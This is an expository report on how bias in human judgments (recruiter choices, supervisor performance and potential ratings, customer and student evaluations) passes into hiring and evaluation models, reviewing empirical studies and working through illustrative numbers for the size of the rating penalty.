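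The study also includes a model that imitates the recruiters, trained to predict whom they would interview. By the usual test, it was the most accurate of the models. Given one applicant the recruiters had interviewed and one they had not, it picked out the interviewed one 77 percent of the time. The standard model's equivalent figure, for telling hired from unhired interviewees, was 64 percent. But the recruiters were bad at predicting who would be hired. Among people who got an interview, the imitation model's scores had no positive relationship with being hired. When the two models preferred different applicants, the company had hired 5 to 8 percent of the imitation model's choices and 17 to 20 percent of the standard model's.

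The reason the standard model selected so few Black and Hispanic applicants is less clear. They made up 13 percent of applications and under 5 percent of hires. Prejudice among interviewers could explain this, as could differences in qualifications. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their target depends on managers' discretion and may be biased. But the exploring model selected far more minority applicants, and its hiring rate stayed well above the recruiters', which suggests that the company had been overlooking minority applicants who could meet its own standard.

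Exploration corrects for missing data but not for unfair labels. If interviewers underrate Black candidates, each extra interview adds a label that is too low, while the exploration bonus shrinks as the data grow. The model would eventually stop selecting them. Li and colleagues saw no such decline over the 16 months they studied, but this was a weak test because the models ran on old records and could learn only from people the company had interviewed.

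The main versions of both models used race, ethnicity and sex as inputs, which is legally risky. When the researchers removed these inputs from the exploring model, the Black and Hispanic share of its selections fell from 24 to 14 percent, still above the recruiters' share.

The study provides little evidence about supervisor ratings because only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period had a performance rating on record, too few to train on. Among those 296, applicants whom recruiters were likely to choose were, if anything, less likely to earn a top rating later. The models' scores tended to rise with the ratings, but the relationship was not always statistically significant.

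### A live experiment

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports an experiment in which a model selected applicants for interviews. A large company trained the model on four years of applications for software engineering jobs, each labeled by whether it had led to a job offer. The inputs were education, past jobs, skills and other words on the résumé, without names or demographic data.

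The model then scored about 40,000 new applicants at one location. It gave roughly 800 of them at least a 10 percent chance of an offer. A random half of these got an interview automatically, and recruiters decided as usual whether to interview the other half. The interviewers did not know about the experiment.

Recruiters working alone interviewed about half of the people the model had approved. About 20 percent withdrew. The recruiters would have rejected the remaining 30 percent, most often for lack of qualifications. When these candidates got an interview anyway, 37 percent passed. They were 14 percent more likely to pass than candidates whom both the model and the recruiters approved, and 18 percent more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were also 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by lines of code added and deleted.

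The model also increased the hiring of women, racial minorities, graduates of less selective colleges and people without a referral. This result shows that a model trained on human decisions doesn't have to repeat the prejudice of the people who made them.

The model beat the recruiters who read résumés, but its labels came from a different group, the interviewers. The productivity result matters more than the interview result because code counts don't depend on an interviewer's opinion. Code counts are a crude measure, though the company had colleagues review each contribution for quality.

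Cowgill also found that recruiters changed their minds when they knew what the model had chosen. Excluding cases where the applicant had withdrawn, recruiters agreed with the model 60 percent of the time when they judged independently and 85 percent when they knew its choice. An employer that shows recruiters the model's scores and later retrains it on their decisions will therefore train the model partly on its own earlier output.

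He also found that a model's weights can mislead auditors about its effects. A model may deduct points for inexperience and still help inexperienced applicants, if the recruiters it replaces penalized them more. In the experiment, the weights and the effects often pointed in opposite directions. The 15 points at St George's show that the program discriminated, but not whether it treated applicants worse than the staff had.

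### When copying removes prejudice

In theory, Cowgill's model should have failed, because it labelled everyone without an offer as 0, including people the recruiters had screened out before an interview. Rambachan and Roth prove that this kind of labelling passes on the selector's prejudice, and Li and colleagues avoided it for that reason.

Cowgill's explanation is that recruiters are inconsistent. A recruiter who dislikes a group will still sometimes choose a candidate from it, because of mood or chance. Each of these choices works like a small experiment, because the candidate gets an interview and the model can learn from the outcome.

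This example applies Cowgill's rule to invented numbers. A recruiter repeatedly chooses one of two applicants to interview. One belongs to a group he dislikes and would pass the interview 30 percent of the time. The other belongs to a group he favors and would pass 10 percent of the time. Let q be how often he chooses the stronger applicant despite his dislike. The average label is then q × 0.30 for the disliked group and (1 − q) × 0.10 for the favored group. The model always chooses the applicant whose group has the higher average label.

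| How often the recruiter chooses the stronger applicant | Average label, disliked group | Average label, favored group | Whom the model chooses | Pass rate, recruiter | Pass rate, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.10 | Favored | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 0.03 | 0.09 | Favored | 12% | 10% |
| 20% | 0.06 | 0.08 | Favored | 14% | 10% |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.07 | Disliked | 16% | 30% |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.05 | Disliked | 20% | 30% |

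The model's choices depend on whether the recruiter it copied gave the disliked group more than 25 percent of interviews. Below that share, the model is worse than the recruiter. If he gave the group one interview in five, for example, the model gives it none, because it applies his usual preference every time. Above 25 percent, the model correctly predicts that the disliked applicants are better and chooses them every time.

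The threshold depends on how much better the disliked applicants are, so copying corrects large mistakes more easily than small ones. If the pass rates were 12 and 10 percent, the recruiter would have to choose the disliked applicant more than 45 percent of the time before the model detected the difference.

A better choice of label makes the problem much easier. If the firm had recorded who got an interview and trained only on those people, as Li and colleagues did, the average labels would be 0.30 and 0.10 however rarely the recruiter chose people from the disliked group, provided he chose enough of them to give a reliable average. This works only if the people he chose were typical of their group.

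In Cowgill's theory, a model also fits past decisions best when the people who made them were consistent, but consistent people make few chance exceptions for the model to learn from. The close match between Franglen's program and the staff at St George's persuaded the school to trust the program, but it was also a sign that the program had little chance of correcting their judgments. In an earlier paper, *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (2019), Cowgill suggests that experts' labels may make worse training data than expected because experts may be too consistent.

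Cowgill's theory that recruiters' inconsistency explains the experiment's results is more developed than the evidence for it. He reports that the gains came from applicants whom recruiters had been unlikely to choose but had judged inconsistently. However, the section on the role of this inconsistency has no text under its heading in the March 2020 draft.

### Why ratings are a harder case

In this example, the recruiter's prejudice determines who gets an interview, but the interviewers rate everyone fairly. The problem is different when a supervisor's prejudice distorts the ratings themselves.

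Cowgill extends his theory to records that undervalue the disliked group's successes. If the discount is large enough, the model will reject that group however inconsistently the recruiter selects candidates. For example, if the pass rate is 30 percent for the disliked group and 10 percent for the other group, the model will reject the disliked group when its successes are recorded at less than a third of their value, even if the recruiter picks at random. If the rates are 12 and 10 percent, a discount of just over a sixth is enough, and if the groups are equally good, any discount is enough.

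Inconsistency among raters has a more limited benefit. Suppose one manager in ten rates women a full point too low and the other nine are fair. If the managers supervise similar staff, the average penalty in the data is 0.1 points, which is the most that the model can pass on to a woman who applies. This is much better for a woman who would have worked for the prejudiced manager, and slightly worse for a woman who would have worked for a fair one. But if all ten managers rate women 0.4 points too low, the average penalty is 0.4 points, and collecting ratings from more managers like them won't reduce it.

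Averaging managers' ratings therefore removes their individual differences but keeps what they have in common. In the formula for how bias passes into a model, those differences are part of the noise, and the managers' shared prejudice is b. An employer can't estimate b from how much its managers agree, because they may share an accurate view of a worker or the same stereotype.

### Language models

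Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, now also screen résumés. An and colleagues (2025) tested several leading models in a large randomized experiment, described in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*. Given equally qualified applicants, the models favored women and disadvantaged Black men.

Prejudice learned from human recruiters might explain the result for Black men, but it would not explain why a model favors women, since recruiters have traditionally been prejudiced against them. Developers train language models on vast amounts of text and then adjust them, partly with people's ratings of the models' answers rather than of workers. Either stage could have produced the pattern, and so could a deliberate attempt to reduce bias. An experiment that varies only the applicants can't separate these causes.

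A researcher could test whether a language model inherits bias from ratings by training one copy on a firm's real performance reviews and another on the same reviews with the rating gap between groups removed, then having both score the same applicants. Managers would have to write the reviews without a language model's help, because otherwise the labels would contain some of that model's bias.

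## How much bias supervisor ratings contain

The worked example set the rating penalty, b, at 0.4 standard deviations to keep the arithmetic easy. In American studies, White workers' ratings average just under 0.3 standard deviations higher than Black workers'. That gap includes any real difference in performance, and researchers have disagreed since the 1980s about how much of it is bias. For women, the most detailed evidence comes from one retail chain, where managers rated women higher than men on performance but lower on potential.

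### How far two supervisors agree

*"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2022) describes how that chain makes its ratings. Each manager rates direct subordinates once a year as low, medium or high on two scales: performance, which is what they achieved in their current job, and potential, which is what they could contribute later. The managers in a district then meet to check that they apply the same standard, though the firm says they rarely change a rating. Many large companies use this three-by-three grid, called a Nine Box, and most give managers little guidance on what potential means. Other employers use longer forms and add up or average the answers.

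Researchers estimate how much of a rating depends on who gives it by comparing two supervisors' ratings of the same workers. A correlation of 1 would mean the two always agree on who is better and by how much. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996) pooled the available studies and found an average correlation of 0.52, which became the standard figure. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) estimated 0.65 from 132 samples, using a method that stops a few very large studies from dominating the result. Supervisors agreed less about managers (0.57) than about other workers (0.68), so the 2024 study advises against using one average for all jobs.

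If the correlation between two supervisors' ratings is 0.65, about a third of the variation in ratings is specific to one supervisor. This variation is the noise in the formula for how bias passes into a model. It averages out in training, but it makes a penalty look smaller than it is. A gap of 0.28 standard deviations of the ratings is 0.35 standard deviations of the part that two supervisors share, or 0.39 if the correlation is only 0.52. The model can learn only the shared part, so these larger figures are closer to the penalty an applicant would face.

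### The gap between Black and White workers

Kraiger and Ford (1985) pooled the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis and found that White workers' ratings were 0.39 standard deviations higher than Black workers' after correcting for noise. Roth, Huffcutt and Bobko (2003) found an uncorrected gap of 0.27 across 37 samples. In the largest of the three meta-analyses, *A Reexamination of Black–White Mean Differences in Work Performance*, McKay and McDaniel (2006) found a gap in ratings of 0.28 across 97 studies.

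An employer can't assume that its own gap is close to this average. McKay and McDaniel's 90 percent interval for ratings runs from −0.15, a gap in favor of Black workers, to 0.70. Hiring practices probably account for some of the spread. McKay and McDaniel point out that firms that hire one racial group on an easier standard seem to get a larger performance gap among their staff. But a firm that makes hiring harder for Black applicants should get a smaller gap, for the reason Rambachan and Roth give.

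If the racial gap in ratings were entirely bias, it should vanish when researchers use counts and test scores instead of managers' opinions, but studies conflict on whether it does. Ford, Kraiger and Schechtman (1986), in *Study of Race Effects in Objective Indices and Subjective Evaluations of Performance*, used 53 samples that had both kinds of measure for the same workers, and found gaps of 0.20 in ratings and 0.21 in objective measures. Chung-Yan and Cronshaw (2002) found 0.30 in ratings and 0.12 in objective measures. *Fairness in Personnel Selection*, which compares White workers with all others, found a gap of 0.28 in ratings and almost none (−0.01) in objective measures. McKay and McDaniel found 0.28 and 0.22, but both figures were 0.21 when they left out a large US Department of Labor dataset, which came mostly from low- and medium-skilled jobs.

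Much of the conflict comes from what researchers count as objective. In the 1986 study, the racial gap in measures such as units produced and complaints was 0.16 by count and 0.22 by rating. For job knowledge and training results, it was 0.34 by test and only 0.23 by rating. Managers therefore seemed to rate Black workers harshly when their ratings were compared with counts of output, but generously when they were compared with written tests. Roth and colleagues found a larger gap in counts of output than in ratings of it, but had only three samples of the counts.

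Even the sign of b depends on which measure of performance is treated as the true one. Ratings are noisier than objective measures, and noise shrinks any gap expressed in standard deviations, so the raw gaps of 0.28 in ratings and 0.22 in objective measures are not quite comparable. McKay and McDaniel's correction for noise raises them to 0.40 and 0.27. If 0.27 is the true difference in performance, fair ratings with the usual amount of noise would show a gap of about 0.19, and the other 0.09 of the observed 0.28 would be b. Without the Labor Department data, b would be about 0.04. If the true difference is instead the one in work samples, fair ratings would show a gap of about 0.39, and b would be roughly −0.1, meaning the bias favors Black workers. If the true difference is zero, as *Fairness in Personnel Selection* found for objective results, b is the whole 0.28.

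None of these measures is clearly the right one. A work sample shows what people can do during a test, which may differ from what they do all year. An output count leaves out much of the job, and managers can affect it by deciding who gets the good assignments.

### Whether the rater's race matters

Without a measure of true performance to check ratings against, researchers have compared supervisors of different races. In Kraiger and Ford's data, White raters scored White workers 0.37 standard deviations above Black workers, and Black raters scored Black workers 0.45 above White workers. Favoritism on both sides could explain these gaps, but so could differences in the workers being rated, because the Black and White raters had not necessarily rated the same people. If Black supervisors happened to have unusually good Black subordinates, fair ratings would produce the same pattern. Also,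 only 14 studies had Black raters, and some of the studies were laboratory experiments.

Sackett and DuBois (1991) compared the ratings that Black and White raters gave the same workers. Mracek (2011) quotes their results in *Locus of Rater-Ratee Race Effects as Influenced by Rating Source*. The two groups' ratings of White workers differed by no more than 0.003 standard deviations, but White raters scored Black workers 0.02 to 0.10 standard deviations lower than Black raters did. Raters of both races scored White workers higher on average, so the favoritism that Kraiger and Ford had found among Black raters mostly disappeared.

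These invented numbers show how much the design can establish.

| Average rating, in standard deviations | From White supervisors | From Black supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| White workers | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Black workers | 0.00 | 0.08 |

The workers are the same in both columns, so the difference of 0.08 must come from the supervisors. But we can't tell from the numbers whether White supervisors rate Black workers too low or Black supervisors rate them too high. The remaining gap of 0.22, on which both groups of supervisors agree, could be a real difference in performance, a prejudice they share, or some of each.

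Sackett and DuBois thought nobody could call the difference in ratings bias without knowing how well the workers actually performed. Stauffer and Buckley (2005) reexamined the same research in *The existence and nature of racial bias in supervisory ratings* and concluded that it does point to racial bias, large enough to matter in practice. Mracek explains their argument that when two groups of raters disagree about the same workers, at least one group's ratings must be distorted.

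Stauffer and Buckley's argument is the stronger one for training data, because a Black worker's label depends partly on who her supervisor is, and that is a fault in the label whichever supervisor is right. But their argument doesn't determine the size of b. In a firm where all the supervisors are White, b is 0.02 to 0.10 if Black raters are accurate and zero if White raters are. If both groups underrate Black workers, b is the difference between the raters plus the penalty they share.

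Even a rating penalty of 0.10 standard deviations adds up if it recurs at each promotion. Suppose ratings follow a bell curve and a firm promotes the top 20 percent of one group at each level. If a second group performs equally well but is rated 0.10 standard deviations lower, about 17 percent of its members are promoted each time. After four promotions, they are 56 percent as likely as members of the first group to have reached the top.

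Other studies with the same design also found a small effect of the rater's race. Pulakos and colleagues (1989), in *Examination of Race and Sex Effects on Performance Ratings*, studied 8,642 American soldiers and found statistically significant effects of race and sex that explained very little of the variation in ratings. Mount, Sytsma and colleagues (1997), in *Rater-Ratee Race Effects in Developmental Performance Ratings of Managers*, used ratings from more than 20,000 bosses and a smaller set of managers whom both Black and White raters had assessed. In the 1995 conference version, White bosses and Black raters of every rank favored managers of their own race, but White peers did not. If White bosses and White peers judge the same managers differently, either the boss's role affects the rating or bosses see different work.

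Mracek tried to settle who was right by comparing ratings with the results of a hands-on test of technical skill. White supervisors rated minority workers above their test results, and the workers' peers did so even more. This is direct evidence against a rating penalty for minority workers, but it comes from a master's thesis and relies on a hands-on test, a kind of measure that itself shows a large racial gap.

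### Performance or prejudice

Psychologists who think the racial gap mostly reflects performance rely heavily on a pattern across different kinds of measure. The table gives McKay and McDaniel's figures for the size of that gap on each measure and how closely the measure tracks cognitive test scores.

| Measure | Black–White gap | Correlation with cognitive ability |
|---|---|---|
| Job knowledge test | 0.53 | 0.49 |
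| Work sample | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Rating of overall performance | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Rating of core tasks | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Promotion | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Rating of help given beyond one's duties | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Absence and lateness | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Rating of personality and social skills | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The racial gap in ratings tends to be larger where cognitive ability matters more, and White workers score higher on average on tests of that ability. A general dislike of Black workers would not obviously produce this pattern, since a prejudiced manager could mark down someone's social skills as easily as her technical work. McKay and McDaniel also cite a 1991 study by Waldman and Avolio, in which most of the gap disappeared once they accounted for cognitive ability, education and experience.

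But a particular stereotype would also produce this pattern. If managers believe that Black workers are friendly but less able, they will mark them down most on the tasks that seem to require ability. Overall ratings fit the performance account less well than the other measures do. The gap in overall ratings is two-thirds larger than the gap in ratings of core tasks, although the two kinds of rating have nearly the same correlation with ability. *Fairness in Personnel Selection* similarly reports that differences in ability predicted a smaller gap in supervisor ratings than the actual one.

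Kraiger and Ford found that the racial gap in ratings was larger in workplaces where Black workers were a small minority. This is further evidence of prejudice, because a manager who knows few Black workers may rely more on stereotypes, and there is no obvious reason for a difference in skill to depend on how many Black colleagues a worker has. Hiring could still explain the result, if firms with few Black workers recruited them differently.

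Evidence on how closely ratings track performance within each group is more favorable to managers. *The Relation of Job Knowledge, Job Performance, and Supervisory Ratings*, which pools 25 studies, found that ratings followed measured work performance more closely for Black workers than for White ones. *Three Approaches to the Investigation of Subgroup Bias in Performance Measurement* used data from Project A, the US Army's large study of soldiers' performance, and found that race generally made no difference to how closely supervisors' ratings followed other measures. Fawkes and colleagues say that reviews are a worse signal of quality for some groups, but neither paper gives any sign that managers respond less to performance when the worker is Black.

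Ratings alone can't separate the two accounts. *Differential Prediction* (2008), a thesis on methods for detecting rating bias, favors an analysis that includes the rater's race, the worker's race and the combination of the two. The Project A study did this and also removed the part of the ratings that other performance measures could explain. Black and White raters still differed in how they rated Black and White soldiers. Using two raters per worker shows how much the raters disagree, and an independent measure of performance gives some indication of which rater is closer to the truth. Supervisors must not be able to influence that measure, and such measures are rare outside the army.

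An experiment can go further by changing the rater's situation while the worker's performance stays fixed. Black Enterprise (2026) describes an experiment by Rackstraw and Opoku-Agyeman in which participants guessed how many questions job candidates had answered correctly. When participants believed that a Black supervisor was overseeing them, their guesses for Black candidates rose by half a question, which closed about 20 percent of the racial gap. That belief couldn't have changed the candidates' scores, so this part of the gap came from the participants. The remaining gap of about two questions could reflect prejudice that the supervisor's presence didn't change or accurate guesses about the candidates. Participants were also guessing strangers' scores, whereas a manager has seen a year of the worker's performance.

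### Women's performance and women's potential

Benson and colleagues analyzed the Nine Box ratings of 29,809 salaried employees at the retail chain from 2011 to 2015. Women were 7.4 percent more likely than men to get the top rating for performance and 28 percent less likely to get the top rating for potential. On the three-point scale, women's average was 0.03 points higher than men's for performance and 0.08 lower for potential. Potential ratings vary little, with about 60 percent of men in the lowest category, so 0.08 points is about 0.14 standard deviations.

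The *Supplemental Appendix for "Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (2025) compares men and women who had the same manager. The gap in potential ratings shrinks only slightly, to 0.07 points, so tougher managers explain little of women's lower ratings. Each year, 11.0 percent of women were promoted, against 12.6 percent of men, and differences in potential ratings account for about half of that gap.

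The researchers then checked whether the managers' forecasts came true. Among people with the same performance and potential ratings, women's performance rating a year later was 0.03 points higher than men's. For comparison, a medium rather than a low potential rating was associated with an increase of 0.09 points. The result was similar for people who had just been promoted. The same managers who recorded women's better performance continued to rate their potential lower.

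Part of the women's 0.03-point advantage at equal ratings is a statistical effect. Ratings are noisy, so a worker's next rating tends to move toward the average of her group, and the women at this firm had the higher average for performance. This effect doesn't justify the managers' forecasts. If potential means future performance, and women as a group perform at least as well as men in the following year, their average rating for potential should not be lower.

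A more serious objection is that the check uses the managers' own performance ratings, which might overrate women. Benson and colleagues address this with data on 1,062 workers for whom the firm had both Nine Box ratings and records of sales per hour against a centrally set goal. Women did better against their goals than men did. Their performance ratings were 0.10 points higher, in line with their sales, but their potential ratings were 0.12 points lower. This is the best evidence in the study because the sales figures don't depend on managers' opinions, though it covers a small and unusual part of the workforce.

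Actual differences in turnover and leave don't appear to explain the gap, though managers might also have expected women to leave or take time off. Women were less likely than men to leave the firm. They took only about 0.05 months more leave per year, and Benson and colleagues calculate that it would take about four extra months to explain the gap. The gap was also present among workers over 50, who are less likely to have young children at home.

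The summary accompanying the study's data and code (2025) gives two causes of the gap: stereotyping, and managers' efforts to keep people who might quit. Managers thought men were more likely to leave, and gave higher potential ratings to people they thought likely to leave. These retention efforts account for only 12 to 14 percent of the gap. The evidence for stereotyping is less direct. The gap was larger in counties where fewer women held management jobs, which fits the idea that managers find it hard to imagine women in roles they seldom see women hold.

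Benson and colleagues conclude that the firm promoted too few women. They compare men and women who were promoted only because openings were plentiful, and report that the women did better afterwards. The published appendix shows a difference in that direction, but the estimates are imprecise. Promotion was associated with a performance rating about 0.03 points higher for these women and 0.02 points lower for these men, and each estimate has a standard error about as large as the estimate itself. The evidence that managers underrate women's potential therefore comes more from the averages and the sales data than from this comparison.

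Results from one retail chain may not hold elsewhere, but more recent work suggests a similar pattern. He, Jachimowicz and Moore, whose abstract Lewis (2025) reprinted in *Her Opportunities*, found that companies were more likely to designate men than women as "high potential". They attribute part of this to passion, a common criterion for potential. When employees expressed passion for their work, evaluators reacted in ways that disadvantaged women and helped men.

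An employer that trains a model on Nine Box ratings can therefore get opposite results depending on whether it uses performance or potential as the target. Potential sounds more suitable for choosing future managers, but those ratings mark women down, while the performance ratings slightly favor women, apparently with good reason. The two ratings come from the same manager, so no single b applies to all the ratings a manager gives.

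### What changes with the form

The size of the racial gap also depends on how many questions the rating form asks. In McKay and McDaniel's data, the gap in overall performance was 0.15 when supervisors answered a single question and 0.37 when the rating combined several answers. One answer is much noisier than an average of several, and noise makes the gap look smaller, so the lower figure doesn't show that a single question is fairer. Under McKay and McDaniel's assumptions about reliability, noise alone would reduce 0.37 to about 0.23. The rest of the difference may come from the kinds of firms that use each form.

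Personio's standard review question is a single item, and noise in the answers can hide part of a gap between groups. A model trained on those answers may show a larger gap, because training averages out the noise.

The gap also depends on what supervisors are asked to rate. It was 0.35 for overall performance but 0.13 for helping beyond one's duties. In the study by Pulakos and colleagues, Black soldiers got higher ratings than White soldiers for military bearing. An employer could shrink the gap in its labels by training on ratings of qualities like these instead of overall performance. Whether that made the labels more accurate would depend on how much the job requires those qualities.

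Supervisors are usually more lenient when a rating will affect someone's pay or promotion than when researchers collect it to test a selection procedure. Much of the evidence on racial gaps comes from ratings collected for research, while employers' files contain mostly ratings used for pay and promotion. McKay and McDaniel couldn't test whether the purpose of a rating changes the racial gap. Leniency could narrow the gap if managers avoid giving Black workers low ratings for fear of a lawsuit, or widen it if they are lenient mainly toward people they like.

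HR Dive reports a University of Toronto study in which customers' ratings showed racial bias on a five-star scale and less of it on a two-point scale. If the gap between groups changes when the same workers are rated on a different form, their performance can't explain the change. But a scale with fewer points also records less about real differences between workers, so a smaller gap isn't necessarily more accurate.

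### Values of b to use in the formula

The table applies the estimates to the earlier worked example, in which the two groups are equally good and 20 percent of the favored group pass the cut-off. The last two columns give the other group's impact ratio when the inputs explain 25 percent of the variance in group membership and when they explain all of it.

| Source of the estimate | b | Impact ratio, 25% explained | Impact ratio, fully revealed |
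|---|---|---|---|
| Race: White raters compared with Black raters of the same workers | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.98 to 0.89 | 0.91 to 0.60 |
| Race: ratings compared with objective measures | 0.04 to 0.09 | 0.95 to 0.90 | 0.82 to 0.63 |
| Race: the whole gap in ratings treated as bias | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| Sex: the whole gap in ratings of potential treated as bias | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.48 |

For race, a builder with no evidence from the firm itself could reasonably start with a b of 0.05 to 0.10 and check how the results change at 0.28. Two quite different methods agree on the lower range, but both would miss a prejudice that Black and White raters share and that also affects the objective measures. For ratings of women's potential, 0.14 is probably too low, because it assumes that women's true potential equals men's, and at the retail chain the women performed slightly better.

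## How much bias customer ratings contain

The cleanest evidence on customer ratings comes from universities, because some assign students to teachers at random and then ask the students to rate them. At one Dutch university, male students rated women 0.21 standard deviations lower than men, and female students rated them 0.08 lower, though the teacher's sex made no difference to the students' grades. For comparison, a reasonable starting value for the racial penalty in supervisor ratings was 0.05 to 0.10. The evidence from clinics, shops and online platforms is less clear, and some of it shows no bias.

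### Raters the employer does not control

Employers use customer ratings well beyond ride-hailing. *Discrimination by Algorithm*, a law review article, says that Home Depot, Starbucks and Uber ask customers to rate workers, and that many firms use algorithms to make employment decisions from such ratings. *An Examination of Whether and How Racial and Gender Biases Influence Customer Satisfaction* (Hekman, Aquino and colleagues, 2010) cites a consulting firm's finding that over two-thirds of organizations used customer surveys to set part of employees' pay in 2006.

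Hekman and colleagues expect customers to be more biased than supervisors. Supervisors put their names on their reviews and may have to defend them, while customers are usually anonymous. Employers can remind supervisors to be accurate and train them to recall specific behavior, but can do little of this with customers. Customer surveys also tend to measure opinions, such as whether the service met expectations, so two customers who got the same service can answer differently because one expected more.

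One clear advantage of customer ratings is their number. In Hekman and colleagues' data, each doctor had ratings from 107 patients on average, while most employees have a rating from only one manager. Averaging over 107 people removes most of the noise from individual moods and tastes, but it keeps any prejudice the patients share, just as averaging managers' ratings does. The customers who respond are also not a random sample. About half of the patients returned the survey, and in a separate study of golf clubs only 27 percent of members responded.

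### A cut-off near the top of the scale

Most customers who rate a worker give the highest score. On one home-services platform, 85 percent gave five stars. Workers' averages are therefore close to the maximum and differ by small fractions of a star.

*Discriminating Tastes* (Rosenblat, Levy and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2017) describes how customer ratings affected Uber drivers. At the time, a driver's score was typically the average of the last 500 rated trips. Drivers whose score fell below a local target, usually around 4.6, risked losing access to the app.

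Suppose, with invented numbers, that two drivers give identical service, but 2% of passengers give driver B one star when they would have given driver A five.

| Out of 100 ratings | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| Five stars | 86 | 84 |
| Four stars | 5 | 5 |
| Three stars | 3 | 3 |
| Two stars | 1 | 1 |
| One star | 5 | 7 |
| Average | 4.66 | 4.58 |

Driver A is above the cut-off and driver B is below it. An average of 500 ratings like these also typically varies by about 0.05 stars by chance. If Uber checks at a random moment, driver A has about an 8 percent chance of being below 4.6, and driver B has about a 66 percent chance.

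The penalty of 0.08 stars is less than a tenth of the standard deviation of a single rating, which is about one star in this example. It does so much damage because ratings stop at five stars, which limits how much a good rating can offset a bad one. At a cut-off of 4.6, a driver needs nine five-star ratings to offset a single one-star rating. Eight passengers in a hundred giving four stars instead of five would lower the average as much as the two who gave one star. Rosenblat and colleagues point out that passengers may think four stars is a good score.

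A model trained to predict who will still be working after a year would learn from this difference even if its training data included no star ratings, just as it would learn from dismissals that follow a biased first review.

### Students who did not choose their teachers

Much like customers, students who rate their teachers are anonymous and untrained, and they answer general questions about satisfaction. Universities also record exam grades, which researchers can compare with the ratings.

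*Gender Bias in Teaching Evaluations* (Mengel, Sauermann and Zölitz, 2018) analyzes 19,952 evaluations from the business and economics school at Maastricht University, covering 2009 to 2013. The school randomly splits the students in each course into groups of up to 15, each with its own instructor. Most of the grade comes from a central exam, which the group's instructor usually doesn't mark. Students with female instructors got the same grades and reported studying the same number of hours as students with male instructors, but they gave their instructors lower ratings.

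Mengel and colleagues found that women who were PhD students got ratings 0.28 standard deviations below those of their male peers, but they found no gap for senior instructors such as lecturers and professors. Students may respect a professor's title whoever holds it. But the university also uses evaluations to decide on tenure, so the women who become professors may be those who taught well enough to get good ratings despite the bias. The gap was also larger in courses with mathematical content.

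Male students with a female instructor even gave lower ratings to the textbooks and the online learning platform, which were the same for everyone in the course. This is weaker evidence of prejudice than it seems. Mengel and colleagues suggest that students may have based their answers about the materials on the answers they had just given about the instructor, and a student who disliked a teacher for good reasons could do that too. The random assignment and the equal grades are better evidence, though grades don't measure everything a student might reasonably value in an instructor, such as patience.

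An experiment can hold the teaching constant. MacNell and colleagues (2015), whose work Mengel and colleagues describe, varied whether students in an online course believed their instructor was a man or a woman. Students gave higher ratings when they believed the instructor was a man, whatever the instructor's actual sex. Because the students never met the instructor, manner and appearance can't explain the difference. The study's weakness is its small sample of 43 students.

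*Student Evaluations of Teaching (Mostly) Do Not Measure Teaching Effectiveness* (Boring, Ottoboni and Stark, 2016) combines that kind of experiment with a much larger natural experiment, which covers 23,001 evaluations of 379 instructors in six compulsory first-year courses at a French university. The ratings were biased against women, even on questions that seem factual, such as how promptly the instructor graded assignments. Boring and colleagues treat instructors as if they were randomly assigned, because students could not pick them individually. Mengel and colleagues are more cautious about French data of this kind, because students chose blocks of three classes and could know the instructors' sex when choosing.

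Older research on the subject is mixed, according to a 2000 review that Mengel and colleagues cite. Researchers also disagree about whether the ratings measure teaching at all. One study concluded that they are a suitable guide to an instructor's influence on dropout and course choice. Another found that students of higher-rated instructors did worse in later, more advanced courses. If the second result is typical, the ratings would be a poor training target even without the bias against women.

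The Maastricht figures need converting before they go into the formula for how bias passes into a model. About 38 percent of the students were women, so the penalty averaged over male and female students was roughly 0.16 standard deviations of a single rating. An employer would usually train on each worker's average rating, and averages vary much less than single ratings. Suppose that real and perceived differences between teachers account for a fifth of the variance in single ratings, and that each teacher has 100 raters. The standard deviation of the averages is then 0.46 times that of single ratings, so the penalty becomes 0.35 standard deviations of the average rating used as the label.

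In the worked example where inputs explain 25 percent of the variance in sex, a b of 0.35 gives women an impact ratio of about 0.64. A builder who mistakenly used 0.16 for b would expect a ratio of 0.82. The one-fifth share is an assumption, but anyone with the individual ratings can calculate the real one.

### Doctors, a bookstore and golf clubs

Hekman and colleagues looked for the same problem among paying customers, in three studies of different kinds.

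The study began with all 113 primary care doctors at a large American health organization. Patients returned 12,091 surveys, and each doctor's score was the percentage of patients who rated them "excellent". Doctors with above-average scores got a 4 percent bonus. The organization also recorded how many medical issues and procedures each doctor handled in a day, how many emails they sent to patients, and how often they prescribed recommended heart drugs.

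Male doctors who prescribed the recommended drugs more often also got better ratings, and so did white doctors. The estimated slope was 0.32 for men and −0.01 for women. It was 0.29 for white doctors and −0.14 for nonwhite doctors, though the −0.14 was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Nonwhite doctors who handled more work in a day got significantly lower ratings.

If this is right, the bias is worse than a fixed penalty. Ratings that rise less with women's performance than with men's can keep women out of the top group even when the averages are equal, as the calculations on uneven penalties showed. Here the ratings did not rise at all with the quality of women's prescribing, so a model trained on them could not learn from them which women prescribed well.

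But the evidence is weak. Only 13 of the doctors were nonwhite, and ten of those were Asian or Pacific Islanders. The full statistical model has 21 predictors for 113 doctors, which makes chance findings likely. It is also odd to expect patients' satisfaction to reflect these measures of performance, because few patients know how often their doctor prescribes heart drugs to other people, and some would rather have a doctor who sees fewer patients and takes more time. Before adjustment, the doctor's sex had almost no correlation with satisfaction (−0.06).

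The bookstore study had a better design. Hekman and colleagues hired actors to perform the same two scripted scenes, in which an employee rings up a book at the wrong price and fails to find another. Each of 86 students saw both scenes with a white man, a white woman or a Black man as the employee. Students who saw the woman rated the employee lower than those who saw the white man. Students who saw the Black man did not give lower ratings overall, but those who showed more unconscious racial bias on a computer test did. Students who saw the woman or the Black man also gave lower ratings to the store itself, including its appearance, although every scene was filmed in the same store.

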